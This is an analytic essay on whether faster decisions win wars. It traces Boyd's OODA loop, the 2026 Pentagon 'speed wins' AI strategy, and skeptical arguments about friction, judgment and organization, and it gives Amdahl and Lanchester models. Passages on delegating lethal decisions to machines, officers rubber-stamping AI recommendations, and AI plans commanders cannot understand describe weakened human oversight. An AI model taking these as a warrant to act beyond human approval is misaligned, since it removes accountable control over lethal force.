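# Skeptical arguments that decision speed rarely decides military outcomes

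## The claim that faster decisions win wars

Decision speed is how quickly a commander, a staff or a machine moves from information to an order. Many defense planners hold that the side that decides faster usually wins. AI software can find and rank targets much faster than an officer can check them, so some of these planners conclude that a force that waits for the officer will lose to one that does not. Skeptics answer that political will, accidents, supply and organization usually matter more than quick decisions, and that armies with a lead in information technology have often gained less from it than they expected. The debate is decades old, but it became an urgent policy question in 2026, when the Pentagon adopted "speed wins" as a maxim for military AI and the United States carried out AI-assisted strikes on Iran.

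Much of the vocabulary comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel. Arguments for faster decisions usually start from his "OODA loop", though later writers have understood it rather differently than he did.

### Boyd's loop

Boyd flew in Korea at the very end of the war, taught air combat for six years, and helped design the F-15 and F-16 fighters. After retiring in 1975, he read military history backwards, from the Second World War to Sun Tzu, and presented what he found in briefings that ran for hours. He revised them constantly but never turned them into a book. Air University Press published the slides two decades after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

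Boyd traced the idea to puzzles in the flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17, according to *A New Conception of War* (Brown, 2018), a history of his influence on the US Marines. A fighter's energy is roughly its speed plus its height. Boyd concluded that a pilot needs an aircraft that can both gain and lose energy quickly, while turning more tightly than the opponent. If an attacker is closing from behind, a defender who can slow and turn abruptly makes the attacker fly past, which puts the defender behind the attacker. Boyd called such a sudden switch a "fast transient".

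The American F-86 regularly beat the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea, where Boyd fought. According to Brown, Boyd later explained that the F-86's bubble canopy and better window heating let its pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls let him switch between maneuvers with less delay. These features helped the pilot know more and carry out his decisions sooner, but they didn't make him think faster.

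Boyd generalized from there. He told his audiences that to win, a force should operate at a faster tempo than its enemy or, better yet, "get inside" the enemy's loop of observation, orientation, decision and action (OODA). Each side watches the situation, makes sense of it, picks a response and carries it out, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. Getting inside the loop means changing the situation again before the enemy has responded to the last change. For example, he turns left to meet an attacker who has already gone right. His next decision then starts from an outdated picture, which gets further from the facts with each round. Eventually the attacker's moves look both threatening and senseless to him, and he overreacts to some and ignores others. Boyd wanted to cause this collapse into confusion, which he thought could defeat an enemy without destroying all his forces.

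Boyd's slides say a force can open the gap by shortening its own reaction time or lengthening the enemy's. If both sides need ten minutes to react, a force can get ahead by cutting its own time to five or by misleading the enemy so thoroughly that he needs twenty. Concealment and deception matter as much as haste, and sometimes patience does too. One of Boyd's favorite examples was the German field marshal Erich von Manstein, who gave up large stretches of territory so that the Red Army would overextend itself, and only then struck back. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, explains that "rapidity" in Boyd's sense included knowing when to slow down.

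Boyd considered orientation, or making sense of what one observes, the most important part of the loop because it governs the other three. He described it as the images and impressions of the world that people form from their heredity, culture, earlier experience and the events in front of them. A commander who expects an attack in the north will look north, read ambiguous reports as signs of a northern attack, and send the reserves north. If the attack comes elsewhere, going through the loop in half the time only gets the reserves to the wrong place sooner. Boyd's 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation" had already argued that anyone who keeps refining a fixed picture of the world, without fresh information from outside it, will drift steadily further from reality.

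He also warned, on one slide, that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos. By harmony he meant that the parts of a force work toward the same end without being told to, and he thought this came from long shared training and from trust between commanders and subordinates. On this account, speed is largely a by-product of that training and trust, because people who know each other's minds need fewer explicit orders and so act sooner.

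John Boyd considered machinery a poor substitute for human thinking. "Machines don't fight wars," he told one audience. "People do it and they use their minds." In a briefing on command and control, he listed American embarrassments, including the evacuation of Saigon and the failed 1980 hostage rescue in Iran, and complained that the institutional response was always more sensors, computers and communications.

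### How the loop became a race

Most officers learned a version that kept little of this, and Boyd is partly to blame. He did recommend a faster tempo in his own early slide, and his historical samples included a German general's principle that each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage. He wrote almost no ordinary prose, and he didn't draw the full loop, with its feedback arrows running through orientation, until 1995, two years before he died. Someone else drew the diagram of four arrows in a circle that many people take for his. According to a review on the website DNI of a later study of his ideas, he often briefed the loop as four steps in sequence, although he came to see that this could not be right, because a creature that stops observing while it decides will not survive long.

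Others then simplified Boyd's idea further. William Lind, who did much to bring Boyd to the Marines' attention, taught that the key was to go through the cycle at a faster absolute speed than the opponent, though he admitted in his handbook that his summary missed some subtleties. The Marine Corps put the short version into its basic manual, *Warfighting*, in 1989 and kept it in the 1997 revision. The novelist Tom Kratman, who scorns the whole idea, quotes the manual's footnote in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*. According to the footnote, whoever keeps completing the cycle faster builds a lead that grows with every round, until events overwhelm the slower side. It presents orientation as a stage to get through on the way to a decision.

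The short version then passed from doctrine into engineering. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, points out that the OODA loop underlies Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of every service in one network. Years before that plan, Osinga (2007), in *Science, Strategy and War*, had set out to correct the reading of Boyd in which victory goes to whoever gets from observation to action fastest. Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, likewise write in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that his subject was relative tempo, which he understood to be different from just acting faster.

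Boyd's authority therefore lends less support to the simple claim that faster decisions win wars than people who cite him tend to suppose. The claim could still be true, since Boyd could have been wrong and the people who simplified him could have been right by accident.

### What "faster" and "win" can mean

Writers on both sides use "speed" for at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement goes away once one asks which.

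*Decision speed*, as defined above, covers how quickly an officer approves a strike, a headquarters produces a plan, or a program chooses which of two incoming drones to shoot first.

*Tempo* is the rate at which a force carries out successive actions relative to its enemy. It depends on decision speed, but also on fuel, ammunition, roads, training and fatigue. A headquarters that cuts its approval time from an hour to a minute may not increase its tempo at all if its guns get shells once a day.

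*Adaptation speed* is how quickly a force changes its equipment, tactics or organization, usually over weeks or months. An army that gets its jammed drones flying on new frequencies within two weeks has adapted fast, even if it made each decision slowly. Greenwood and Hoffman take the war between Russia and Ukraine as proof that war is a competition in learning and adaptation.

"Win" can also refer to an engagement, a campaign or a war. An engagement is a single fight lasting from seconds to a few days. A campaign is a series of linked operations toward a larger military objective. A war ends in a political result, which one side may obtain after losing most of the fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who served two tours in Vietnam, writes in his foreword to Brown's book that his generation of officers was troubled that American forces had won every battle there, often with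 heavy losses, and the country had still failed to win the war. Boyd thought the United States lost the war at home, because its leaders counted physical things while North Vietnam fought for public opinion. He also thought the Germans had been best at winning battles and the British at winning wars.

Evidence that speed matters at one level of war does not automatically apply to another. A ship's defenses may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and nobody disputes that a slow decision loses that engagement, but this does not show that a government should choose its war aims quickly. Greenwood and Hoffman report that some scholars found it hard to extend Boyd's ideas from air combat to the higher levels of war, and they partly agree. In their view, strategy is less about deciding fast than about identifying the right problem, and it is developed through argument among allies, staffs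 and specialists, whereas Boyd's loop describes something closer to one mind. They propose replacing the loop, for strategists, with a model that begins with "discovery" and puts an explicit assessment of risk next to the decision.

### The case for speed in 2026

The most authoritative recent statement of the case for speed comes from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. On 9 January 2026 the department issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. The central memorandum is the department's AI strategy (2026), a six-page document issued under Hegseth's name. He describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". He wants the department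 to "weaponize learning speed" and to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables. He also accepts some risk to alignment, the usual term for how reliably an AI system does what people intend, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

His under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a U.S. Space Force announcement, the Department of the Air Force then said its own data and AI strategies built on the secretary's "Speed Wins" priority.

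Most of the speed that Hegseth's memorandum calls for is adaptation speed. He orders that troops get the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" is to meet monthly, with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Developers are to collect feedback from the field within days and release updates faster than the enemy can adapt, and one project, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons in "hours not years". Decision speed comes up mainly in another of the seven flagship projects, Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.) All seven projects must also report on their "operational cycle-time", which could mean either kind of speed.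 The memorandum does not call for removing human approval from the kill chain.

Other writers go on to that question. The plainest version is an opinion article that The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published in May 2026. AI can squeeze the observe and orient steps to almost nothing, its writer argues, but it cannot squeeze a person's thinking. So long as a human sits at the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed, however good the tools around that human become. An adversary who lets the machine go all the way round the loop will run at machine speed, meaning faster than a person could review each decision, and the difference between the two is orders of magnitude. ("Orient" in this account means processing data, which is a good deal narrower than what Boyd had in mind.)

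The article's best material is about computer networks. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That interval fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. It is projected to fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. If an attacker needs only minutes, he can get in while a repair written by the defender's software waits for a person to read it.

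The writer also argues that when a system draws on more intelligence than any person could read in the time available, the reviewer can catch glaring mistakes but cannot check the reasoning, and under pressure will tend to approve whatever the system produces. Review then slows the force down without providing the safety that was supposed to justify the delay.

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, describe the same problem from inside the headquarters in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to a 1950s television comedy in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind as it speeds up and hide the chocolates in their mouths and hats. They expect masses of sensors and unmanned weapons to produce decisions at a rate the officers in the chain do not control. The human step, which is the slowest, becomes a bottleneck that limits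 everything downstream. The damage compounds because each decision waiting in the queue rests on older information than the one before it, and machines that depend on one another fall out of step. Officers will respond by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting the machine's recommendations without checking them, or quietly changing its settings to slow the flow. Hill and Gerras expect each of these responses to make the system worse while everyone keeps up the appearance of human control.

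Looking further ahead, Michael Raska of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore imagines "Super OODA Loops" in *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He projects that within two decades, highly autonomous systems will anticipate an enemy's moves, adapt to changing tactics, and act on preset rules in situations too fast for people. Uncrewed aircraft would maneuver before an opponent could detect them and devise a counter.

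### From speed to wider AI authority

Put together, these writings contain an argument that starts from a belief about war and ends in a recommendation about machines. Few of its advocates set it out in full, but it has four steps:

1. Speed decides outcomes. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Human approval is the main delay between information and action.
3. Wider delegated authority removes that delay. (Delegated authority is the range of actions a system may take without fresh human approval.)
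4. Rivals will delegate if we do not.

In its strongest AI-era form, the claim that faster decisions win wars is that the side whose machines decide faster than people can will win future wars. This machine-speed premise is the first step in an argument that a military which wants to win should let its machines do more without human approval. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) comes close to stating this premise. Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to "prove to be decisive".

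The claim about human approval relies on the image of a person at the "decide" step. The claim that delegation cures the delay follows from it if nothing else in the chain is nearly as slow. A cautious government might accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to keep its officers in charge, even if that makes operations slower. The point about rivals answers this objection. According to The Cipher Brief, a government can make that choice only while the other side does the same, and adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling".

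People who accept much of this reasoning still reach different conclusions. The Cipher Brief article favors having a human make most defense decisions, including those in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, and limits its argument to cases where the difference in speed between attacker and defender is becoming the determining factor. It distinguishes repairing an isolated computer system without approval from choosing people to kill without approval, because only the repair can be undone.

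Annett would vary the human's role rather than remove the human. A person could approve each action ("in the loop"), supervise with the ability to step in ("on the loop"), or shape the goals and thresholds within which the machine works ("near the loop"). Authority would shift between these arrangements as the pace and the risk of escalation change.

Hill and Gerras think military AI that can make lethal decisions without human intervention is "probably inevitable", though they say they take no pleasure in that conclusion.

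## Theories of friction, judgment and organization

Advocates of giving AI more authority treat decision-making as the slow and important part of fighting. Theorists who doubt this ask what else takes time in war, and which part of a decision a computer speeds up.

### Friction

The oldest objection comes from Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, which his widow published, he wrote that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He used "friction" to mean whatever separates real war from war on paper.

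Clausewitz explained friction by describing a journey. A traveller expects to cover the last two stages of the day, four or five leagues on a good road, without trouble. At the next post he finds no fresh horses, or bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and in the end is glad to find any lodging at all. An army can be delayed in many more ways. A battalion consists of individual men, even if it looks like a single solid piece on paper, and the least important of them can hold up the rest. Danger and exhaustion make the delays worse.

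Clausewitz writes that fog can hide the enemy, keep a report from reaching the general, or stop a battery from firing at the right moment. Rain can turn a battalion's three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave the cavalry stuck in the mud. Only the hidden enemy and the missing report affect what the general decides. The others disrupt the execution of orders he has already given. If he had cut his deliberation from an hour to a minute, the battalion would still have arrived about four hours late.

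In the 1990s some American officers thought computers would end much of this. Admiral William Owens expected networks of sensors to track most or all of the important objects in a block of land, sea and air 200 nautical miles on a side. Barry Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had worked on the official survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War, argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that such hopes would fail because friction has three sources that no equipment can remove. People get tired and frightened, and can absorb only so much. The knowledge a commander needs is scattered across places, organizations and other people's heads, so some is always out of reach. And combat is nonlinear, meaning that very small differences can have very large effects.

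His account of the Philippines in 1941, which draws on the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, shows that commanders can fail to act on a warning even when they have time. News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, but American commanders did not take it as a sign that they were next. They wrongly believed that Japanese fighters based on Formosa lacked the range to reach them, and they correctly assumed that Japan's large carriers were busy at Hawaii.

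For nonlinearity Watts turned to a simulation by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Two armies, Blue and Red, wear each other down in steps. If B and R are their numbers at step n, then

$$B_{n+1} = B_n - R_n/2048, \qquad R_{n+1} = R_n - B_n/512$$

so each Blue soldier does four times as much damage as each Red one. Either side calls for 300 reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces pass a set limit, waits 70 steps for them to arrive, and withdraws if things get bad enough. One would expect extra Red troops to help Red. When Blue starts with 830 soldiers they do: Blue beats any Red force up to 2,696 and loses to anything larger. When Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 soldiers and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner flips back and forth in between. The flips generally disappear if reinforcements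 arrive on a fixed schedule. The unpredictability therefore comes from commanders reacting to the battle, which is exactly what faster decisions would let them do more often. The RAND researchers warned against assuming that real battles behave this way, and Watts treats the result as suggestive.

He concludes that technology can reduce friction in one place but that friction will grow sharply in another. Digital networks give an enemy new things to fake, and a commander who can see more may feel pressed to make life-and-death choices faster. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, reaches much the same conclusion about newer sensors, networks and autonomous systems.

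Watts's own book contains the best reply to his argument. He argues that outcomes depend on the difference between the two sides' friction, not its absolute level, and that nonlinearity can turn a small advantage into a huge one. He proposes decision-cycle time as a rough measure of that difference. He estimates that by 15 May 1940 the German advance into France resembled a chess game in which Germany moved twice for each Allied move, and that the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991 was, if anything, slightly larger. So even if friction is permanent, the faster side may still win because it has less of it. Watts has a strong case against anyone who promises to eliminate the fog of war, but a much weaker one against a planner who only wants to be less confused than the enemy.

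An advocate of machine authority could argue that if people are one source of friction, removing some of them from decisions should reduce it. That may well be true of tired officers approving targets. But friction would still come from scattered information, nonlinearity, and the people who drive supply trucks and choose war aims.

### Judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay start from the decision itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide it into data, prediction, judgment and action, which they match to Boyd's observing, orienting, deciding and acting. By prediction they mean filling in missing information from the information one has, so that recognizing a tank in a photograph counts as much as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Judgment means settling what is worth having and how bad each kind of error would be.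 In their view, the recent advances in AI are advances in prediction. (Boyd's orientation covered much more than prediction.)

Suppose a drone films six trucks on a road at night. The *data* are the video, some intercepted radio traffic and records of earlier convoys. Software uses them to make a *prediction* that there is a 90 percent chance the trucks carry rockets and a 10 percent chance they carry families leaving a village.

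Whether to strike is a matter of *judgment*. Call the value of destroying the rockets G and the harm of killing the families H. If p is the probability of rockets, striking makes sense when pG is greater than (1 − p)H, or

$$p > \frac{H}{G+H}$$

Suppose two commanders see the same video and the same forecast, which gives a 90 percent chance that a strike would be correct. One judges the harm of a mistaken strike (H) to be four times the gain from a correct one (G), so this commander needs to be more than 80 percent sure and orders the strike. The other judges H to be nineteen times G, needs to be more than 95 percent sure, and holds fire. A better computer could refine the 90 percent estimate, but it could not determine the ratio of H to G from the video.

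The next step is *action*. The nearest aircraft is twenty minutes away, and the trucks may have reached a town by the time it arrives, which would produce new data and might change the answer. Cutting the prediction time from ten minutes to ten seconds has helped, but the commander still has to consider the families and wait for the aircraft.

The argument then draws on an economic idea: when bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter because they eat the two together. Similarly, when prediction gets easier, an army makes more predictions, and each one needs good data and someone's judgment about what matters. A staff that used to examine five convoys a day may now have a hundred to consider. Goldfarb and Lindsay see this as part of a long pattern. Industrial machinery automated action, and digital sensors later automated much of observation. Each time, the burden shifted to another part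 of the decision-making, which often needed more people than before.

They do not think every case needs a fresh human decision. If a commander can say in advance exactly what should happen in which conditions, one act of judgment can cover thousands of cases, and a machine can apply it. How well this works depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
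| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Supporters of wider AI authority can accept nearly all of this. If judgment becomes scarcer and more valuable as predictions multiply, it also becomes the bottleneck, as Hill and Gerras fear it will in the headquarters. Both camps expect officers to face more choices than they can think about, but they disagree about how many of those choices an officer can safely settle beforehand. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the number to be small, because well-defined problems with plentiful data are rare in war. They also expect a clever enemy to try to change any problem the software solves well. For example, an opponent who learns that the software looks for trucks in convoy will send the rockets in ambulances, or move families alongside them. Goldfarb and Lindsay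 therefore expect AI to make some wars longer and less decisive, as opponents attack the data and the political agreement the machines depend on.

Lindsay has left open whether judgment must be human. In an article from Georgia Tech, his university, he asked when we will automate judgment and whether parts of it resist automation. In 2026 a language model can discuss the families and the rockets at length and will propose a value for H if asked. The claim that AI can only predict is therefore less accurate than it was as a description of the software, but it holds up better as a claim about authority. Nineteen is the right number for an army because a government that answers for the strike has adopted it, and that government remains answerable however good a machine is at ethics.

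Another common reply is that people are bad at judgment too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which draws on assessments by about 2,000 national security officials, finds that their intuitions are "overwhelmingly overconfident". That finding is serious, but overconfidence is an error about how likely things are. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, it is a flaw in human prediction, which they already expect machines to take over, and it is little evidence that officials choose the wrong aims.

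### Organization

A new information system can slow a force down even when the force has good data and clear judgment. Lindsay explains this by arguing that military information systems work well when the problem is stable and the organization has settled procedures for solving it. Geography, shared infrastructure, doctrine and even tacit restraint between enemies can make a problem stable. When the problem keeps changing, or the organization does not fit it, people have to negotiate access to data, patch software and reconcile conflicting accounts of events, which adds to the work the system was meant to reduce.

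Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, applied this to AI. He argues that commercial AI succeeds because peaceful economies supply standard data and broad agreement about goals, both of which war tends to destroy. He assessed war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. Such tasks have well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of examples to learn from, and clear goals and feedback. They do not require long chains of reasoning or common sense, an explanation of the answer, or physical dexterity. They tolerate some error, and the pattern to be learned does not change quickly. Lindsay found that war easily meets only the condition of tolerating error, and does not meet even that in nuclear operations or hostage rescues.

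He argues that AI needs the patterns it learns from to change slowly. If AI speeds up war, as people expect, the situations it learned from will go out of date sooner, so its use will undermine a condition it needs to work.

The idea that machines are needed because people are too slow is also old. In the 1980s the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative planned an automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles, and its planners justified the automation on the grounds that only a few minutes would be available. David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of its advisory panels, resigned and published his reasons in 1985. He wrote that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would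 leave no time for repairs, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. Programmers would therefore have the least chance to correct the software where a force most needed its speed.

Lindsay expects each new system to add to the coordination work. He notes that real military software involves many nested loops, rather than the single "man in the loop" that writers on AI often describe. These loops connect agencies and allies that guard their data and disagree about priorities, and people have to keep them all working. He concludes that an army that relies more on AI will also rely more on people.

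In the same article he joked that war "at machine speed" is "just 10 years away, and it always will be", which looks about half right three years later.

The remark was never quite true of single engagements, and Lindsay acknowledged that many drones and other weapons already had fully automated modes. Since then, the United States has used AI in its strikes on Iran, and attacks on computer networks have become much faster. Anyone who took the remark to mean that military AI would remain a future prospect was wrong. The remark has been more accurate about whole wars. The pace of an American campaign still depends on ships, munitions, allies and presidents, and the Pentagon's strategy describes automated battle management as something still to be built.

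The theory behind the joke held up better in 2026. Lindsay expected AI to do best in the most bureaucratic parts of war, such as logistics, intelligence analysis and operations research. Preparing targets for an air campaign is fairly bureaucratic work, with databases, coordinates, standard forms and a daily schedule, so success there is roughly what he would predict. But the theory could explain almost any success this way, because whenever AI works, one can say afterwards that the problem must have been stable. A proper test would require someone to rate the stability of each task before the software went into service, and then check whether the ratings predicted the results.

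Some of the eight conditions have also lost their force. Models in 2026 follow long chains of reasoning, draw on broad background knowledge and explain their answers, although an explanation may not match how the model reached its conclusion. They can do useful work on a new kind of task without thousands of examples. They can also write and repair software quickly, which weakens Parnas's point for any war that lasts more than a few hours. Even with better models, commanders still lack clear feedback and agreed goals, and they still face an enemy who adapts.

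### Reasoning

Other skeptics think that AI will fail at command because of the way it reasons. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, then both at the University of Leicester, argue that war demands abductive logic, while machine learning relies on inductive logic. They say neither can replace the other, so no amount of data or computing power will make AI much use in tactical or strategic command.

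Induction infers a general pattern from many cases, while abduction, a term from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, starts with a puzzling fact and guesses at an explanation. For example, a patrol might find an enemy camp deserted, with food still cooking. Induction from earlier empty camps might suggest that the enemy has withdrawn as usual. A good sergeant notices the food and wonders whether someone warned the enemy or the patrol has walked into an ambush. Past cases may not include an empty camp with food still cooking. Hunter and Bowen credit the idea behind their paper to Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*, and TechTalks' *Abductive inference* gives the same diagnosis for general readers, calling machine learning algorithms "inductive inference engines".

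Command does seem to need abduction. The argument is weaker where it infers what a system can do from how it learned. People also learn from examples, and nobody concludes that they can only extrapolate. A model looking for a fault in a program starts from a surprising failure, proposes a cause that would account for it, and runs a test. This is abduction by any ordinary definition, and models now do it routinely. By late 2026 they had also proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, which requires devising intermediate steps as well as repeating familiar patterns. Hunter and Bowen cannot easily exempt these models as a new kind of AI, because the models are still machine learning with more data and computing power, which the paper claimed would not help.

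Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is complex enough to contain such problems, and war is presumably no simpler. But people play *Magic* quite well. Undecidability rules out only a method that is always right, and human commanders have never had one. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport raised a similar objection to another impossibility argument. He replied that its proponents had shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

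The claim is therefore wrong about what machine learning can never do, but a weaker version holds. A model that makes a hundred bad guesses and one good one still succeeds in mathematics or programming, because people can check the proof or run the program. A commander with a hundred explanations for an empty camp can't test them all, the enemy may have arranged the evidence, and the answer may come too late to learn from. Skill at mathematics therefore doesn't show that a model can command well, and wargames with language models offer more direct evidence.

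If the machines turn out to be good at it, commanders may not understand the plans they produce. Writers in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argue that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, even though its most decisive recommendations may be impossible for humans to understand. A commander who cannot follow a plan will struggle to see which losses are being accepted and on whose behalf. In the convoy example, this would be like receiving the order to strike without learning that families might be in the trucks.

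In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen makes an argument about reasoning and a stronger one about accidents. In the first, he adopts Boyd's view that orientation gives observations their meaning, and argues that machines cannot supply orientation because they lack a human commander's intuition, empathy and moral leadership. Insofar as this argument depends on the limits of inductive logic, it has the same weakness as Hunter and Bowen's claim.

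Johnson's argument about accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, so people on the spot need freedom to improvise. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next so quickly that someone at the center has to be able to stop it. A system with both properties needs local freedom and central control, which conflict. Johnson puts AI algorithms in this category. Suppose a false radar track causes one side's software to launch interceptors, and the other side's software classifies the launch as an attack. Each program's output may have been reasonable given its data. The danger comes from the speed of the exchange and grows as the machines get faster. Johnson adds that confining AI to tactical decisions will not contain the damage, because a small clash can have large political effects.

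On this view, the delay from human approval is partly a safety margin. Armies could build in slack by other means, much as stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two enemies would find it harder to agree on the rules. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* is more hopeful, suggesting that Western forces may be particularly well placed to use AI because they have long let junior commanders decide for themselves. Delegating decisions in this way would help with complexity but, as Perrow argued, not with tight coupling.

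The skeptical case does not depend on Hunter and Bowen, since its better arguments hold even if the machine is intelligent. Rain delays a battalion however good the general's adviser is. A government has to answer for a strike whether a person or a program proposed it, and agencies will keep quarrelling over data even when the software that uses it is brilliant. None of these theories is quantitative, however. Clausewitz's general gains almost nothing from deciding faster because his battalion has an eight-hour march ahead of it. If the march took five minutes, his hour of deliberation would be most of the delay.

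## Mathematical models of what faster decisions can add

Simple arithmetic shows how much Clausewitz's general gains by deciding faster. Slightly longer calculations show how speed trades off against the size of an army, the harm done by its mistakes and its stock of weapons. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### Bottlenecks

*Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) treats one trip round Boyd's loop as the sum of the times its four steps take. Suppose deciding takes up a share p of the total, and a computer makes it k times faster. The other steps still take 1 − p of the old time, and deciding now takes p/k. The whole cycle therefore speeds up by a factor of

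$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job they can share.

| Share of the cycle spent deciding | Deciding 10 times faster | Deciding 100 times faster | Deciding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Making decisions a hundred times faster speeds up the whole cycle by only about a quarter if deciding takes a fifth of the time, but makes it about 9.2 times as fast if deciding takes nine-tenths. If Clausewitz's general cuts an hour's thought to a minute before an eight-hour march, he finishes thinking and marching 1.12 times as fast. With a five-minute march, he finishes almost 11 times as fast.

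The table also shows that when deciding takes half the cycle or less, software that lets an officer decide ten times faster brings most of the gain that removing the officer would bring. Removing the officer adds a lot more only when deciding takes up nearly all the time, as it may in a ship's defense against missiles.

The formula describes one target going through the steps in order. A headquarters usually handles many at once, with staff approving tomorrow's targets while aircraft attack today's. The slowest step then sets the daily total. If officers can approve 30 targets a day and aircraft can strike 50, faster approval can raise the total from 30 to at most 50. If aircraft can strike only 20, faster approval only lengthens the queue for aircraft. Hill and Gerras's warning about the human bottleneck applies only in the first case.

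An advocate of speed could reply that a small gain is sometimes enough. Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for 50 minutes, and finding and striking it takes 60 minutes, including 12 for the decision. Making the decision a hundred times faster cuts the total to about 48 minutes, so the strike arrives before the launcher leaves. Saving the same 12 minutes would make no difference if the target were a bridge, because a bridge doesn't move.

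### Speed against numbers

A force that gets through its cycle faster may destroy more of the enemy per hour. To see how many extra troops the enemy would need to cancel that advantage, analysts often start from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. His model of aimed fire assumes that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units, and b and r are the kills that each Blue and each Red unit makes per hour, then

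$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

Multiply the first equation by bB and the second by rR. Both right-hand sides become −brBR, so the left-hand sides are equal:

$$bB\frac{dB}{dt} = rR\frac{dR}{dt}$$

Integrating gives

$$bB^2 - rR^2 = \text{constant}$$

If the constant is positive, Blue still has units left when Red has none. This is Lanchester's square law: a side's strength is its kill rate times the square of its numbers. The sides are evenly matched when

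$$\frac{R}{B} = \sqrt{\frac{b}{r}}$$

If each Blue unit kills 50 percent faster than each Red unit, Red can cancel the advantage with about 22 percent more units, because the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22. Still, the advantage isn't small. If 1,000 Blue units fight 1,000 Red ones to the end, Blue destroys them all and has 577 left. If Red brings 1,225, the two sides destroy each other completely.

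This can be combined with the bottleneck formula if the kill rate rises in proportion to the speed of the whole cycle. To offset decisions made a hundred times faster, the enemy would then need about 12 percent more units if deciding originally took a fifth of the cycle, and about three times as many if it took nine-tenths.

The square law assumes that every unit can see and shoot every enemy unit, and switches to a new target as soon as one falls. It also assumes constant kill rates and no retreats or reinforcements. Lanchester also had a linear law, for one-on-one fights and for fire into an area without seeing individual targets. Each side's losses then depend on the product of the two sides' numbers, and bB − rR stays constant. Under the linear law, Red needs 50 percent more units to cancel a 50 percent higher kill rate. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*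 (2025) applies the square law to direct fire and linear laws to indirect fire and ancient combat with hand weapons. Most modern battles mix direct and indirect fire, so the value of a faster kill rate could lie anywhere between the two results.

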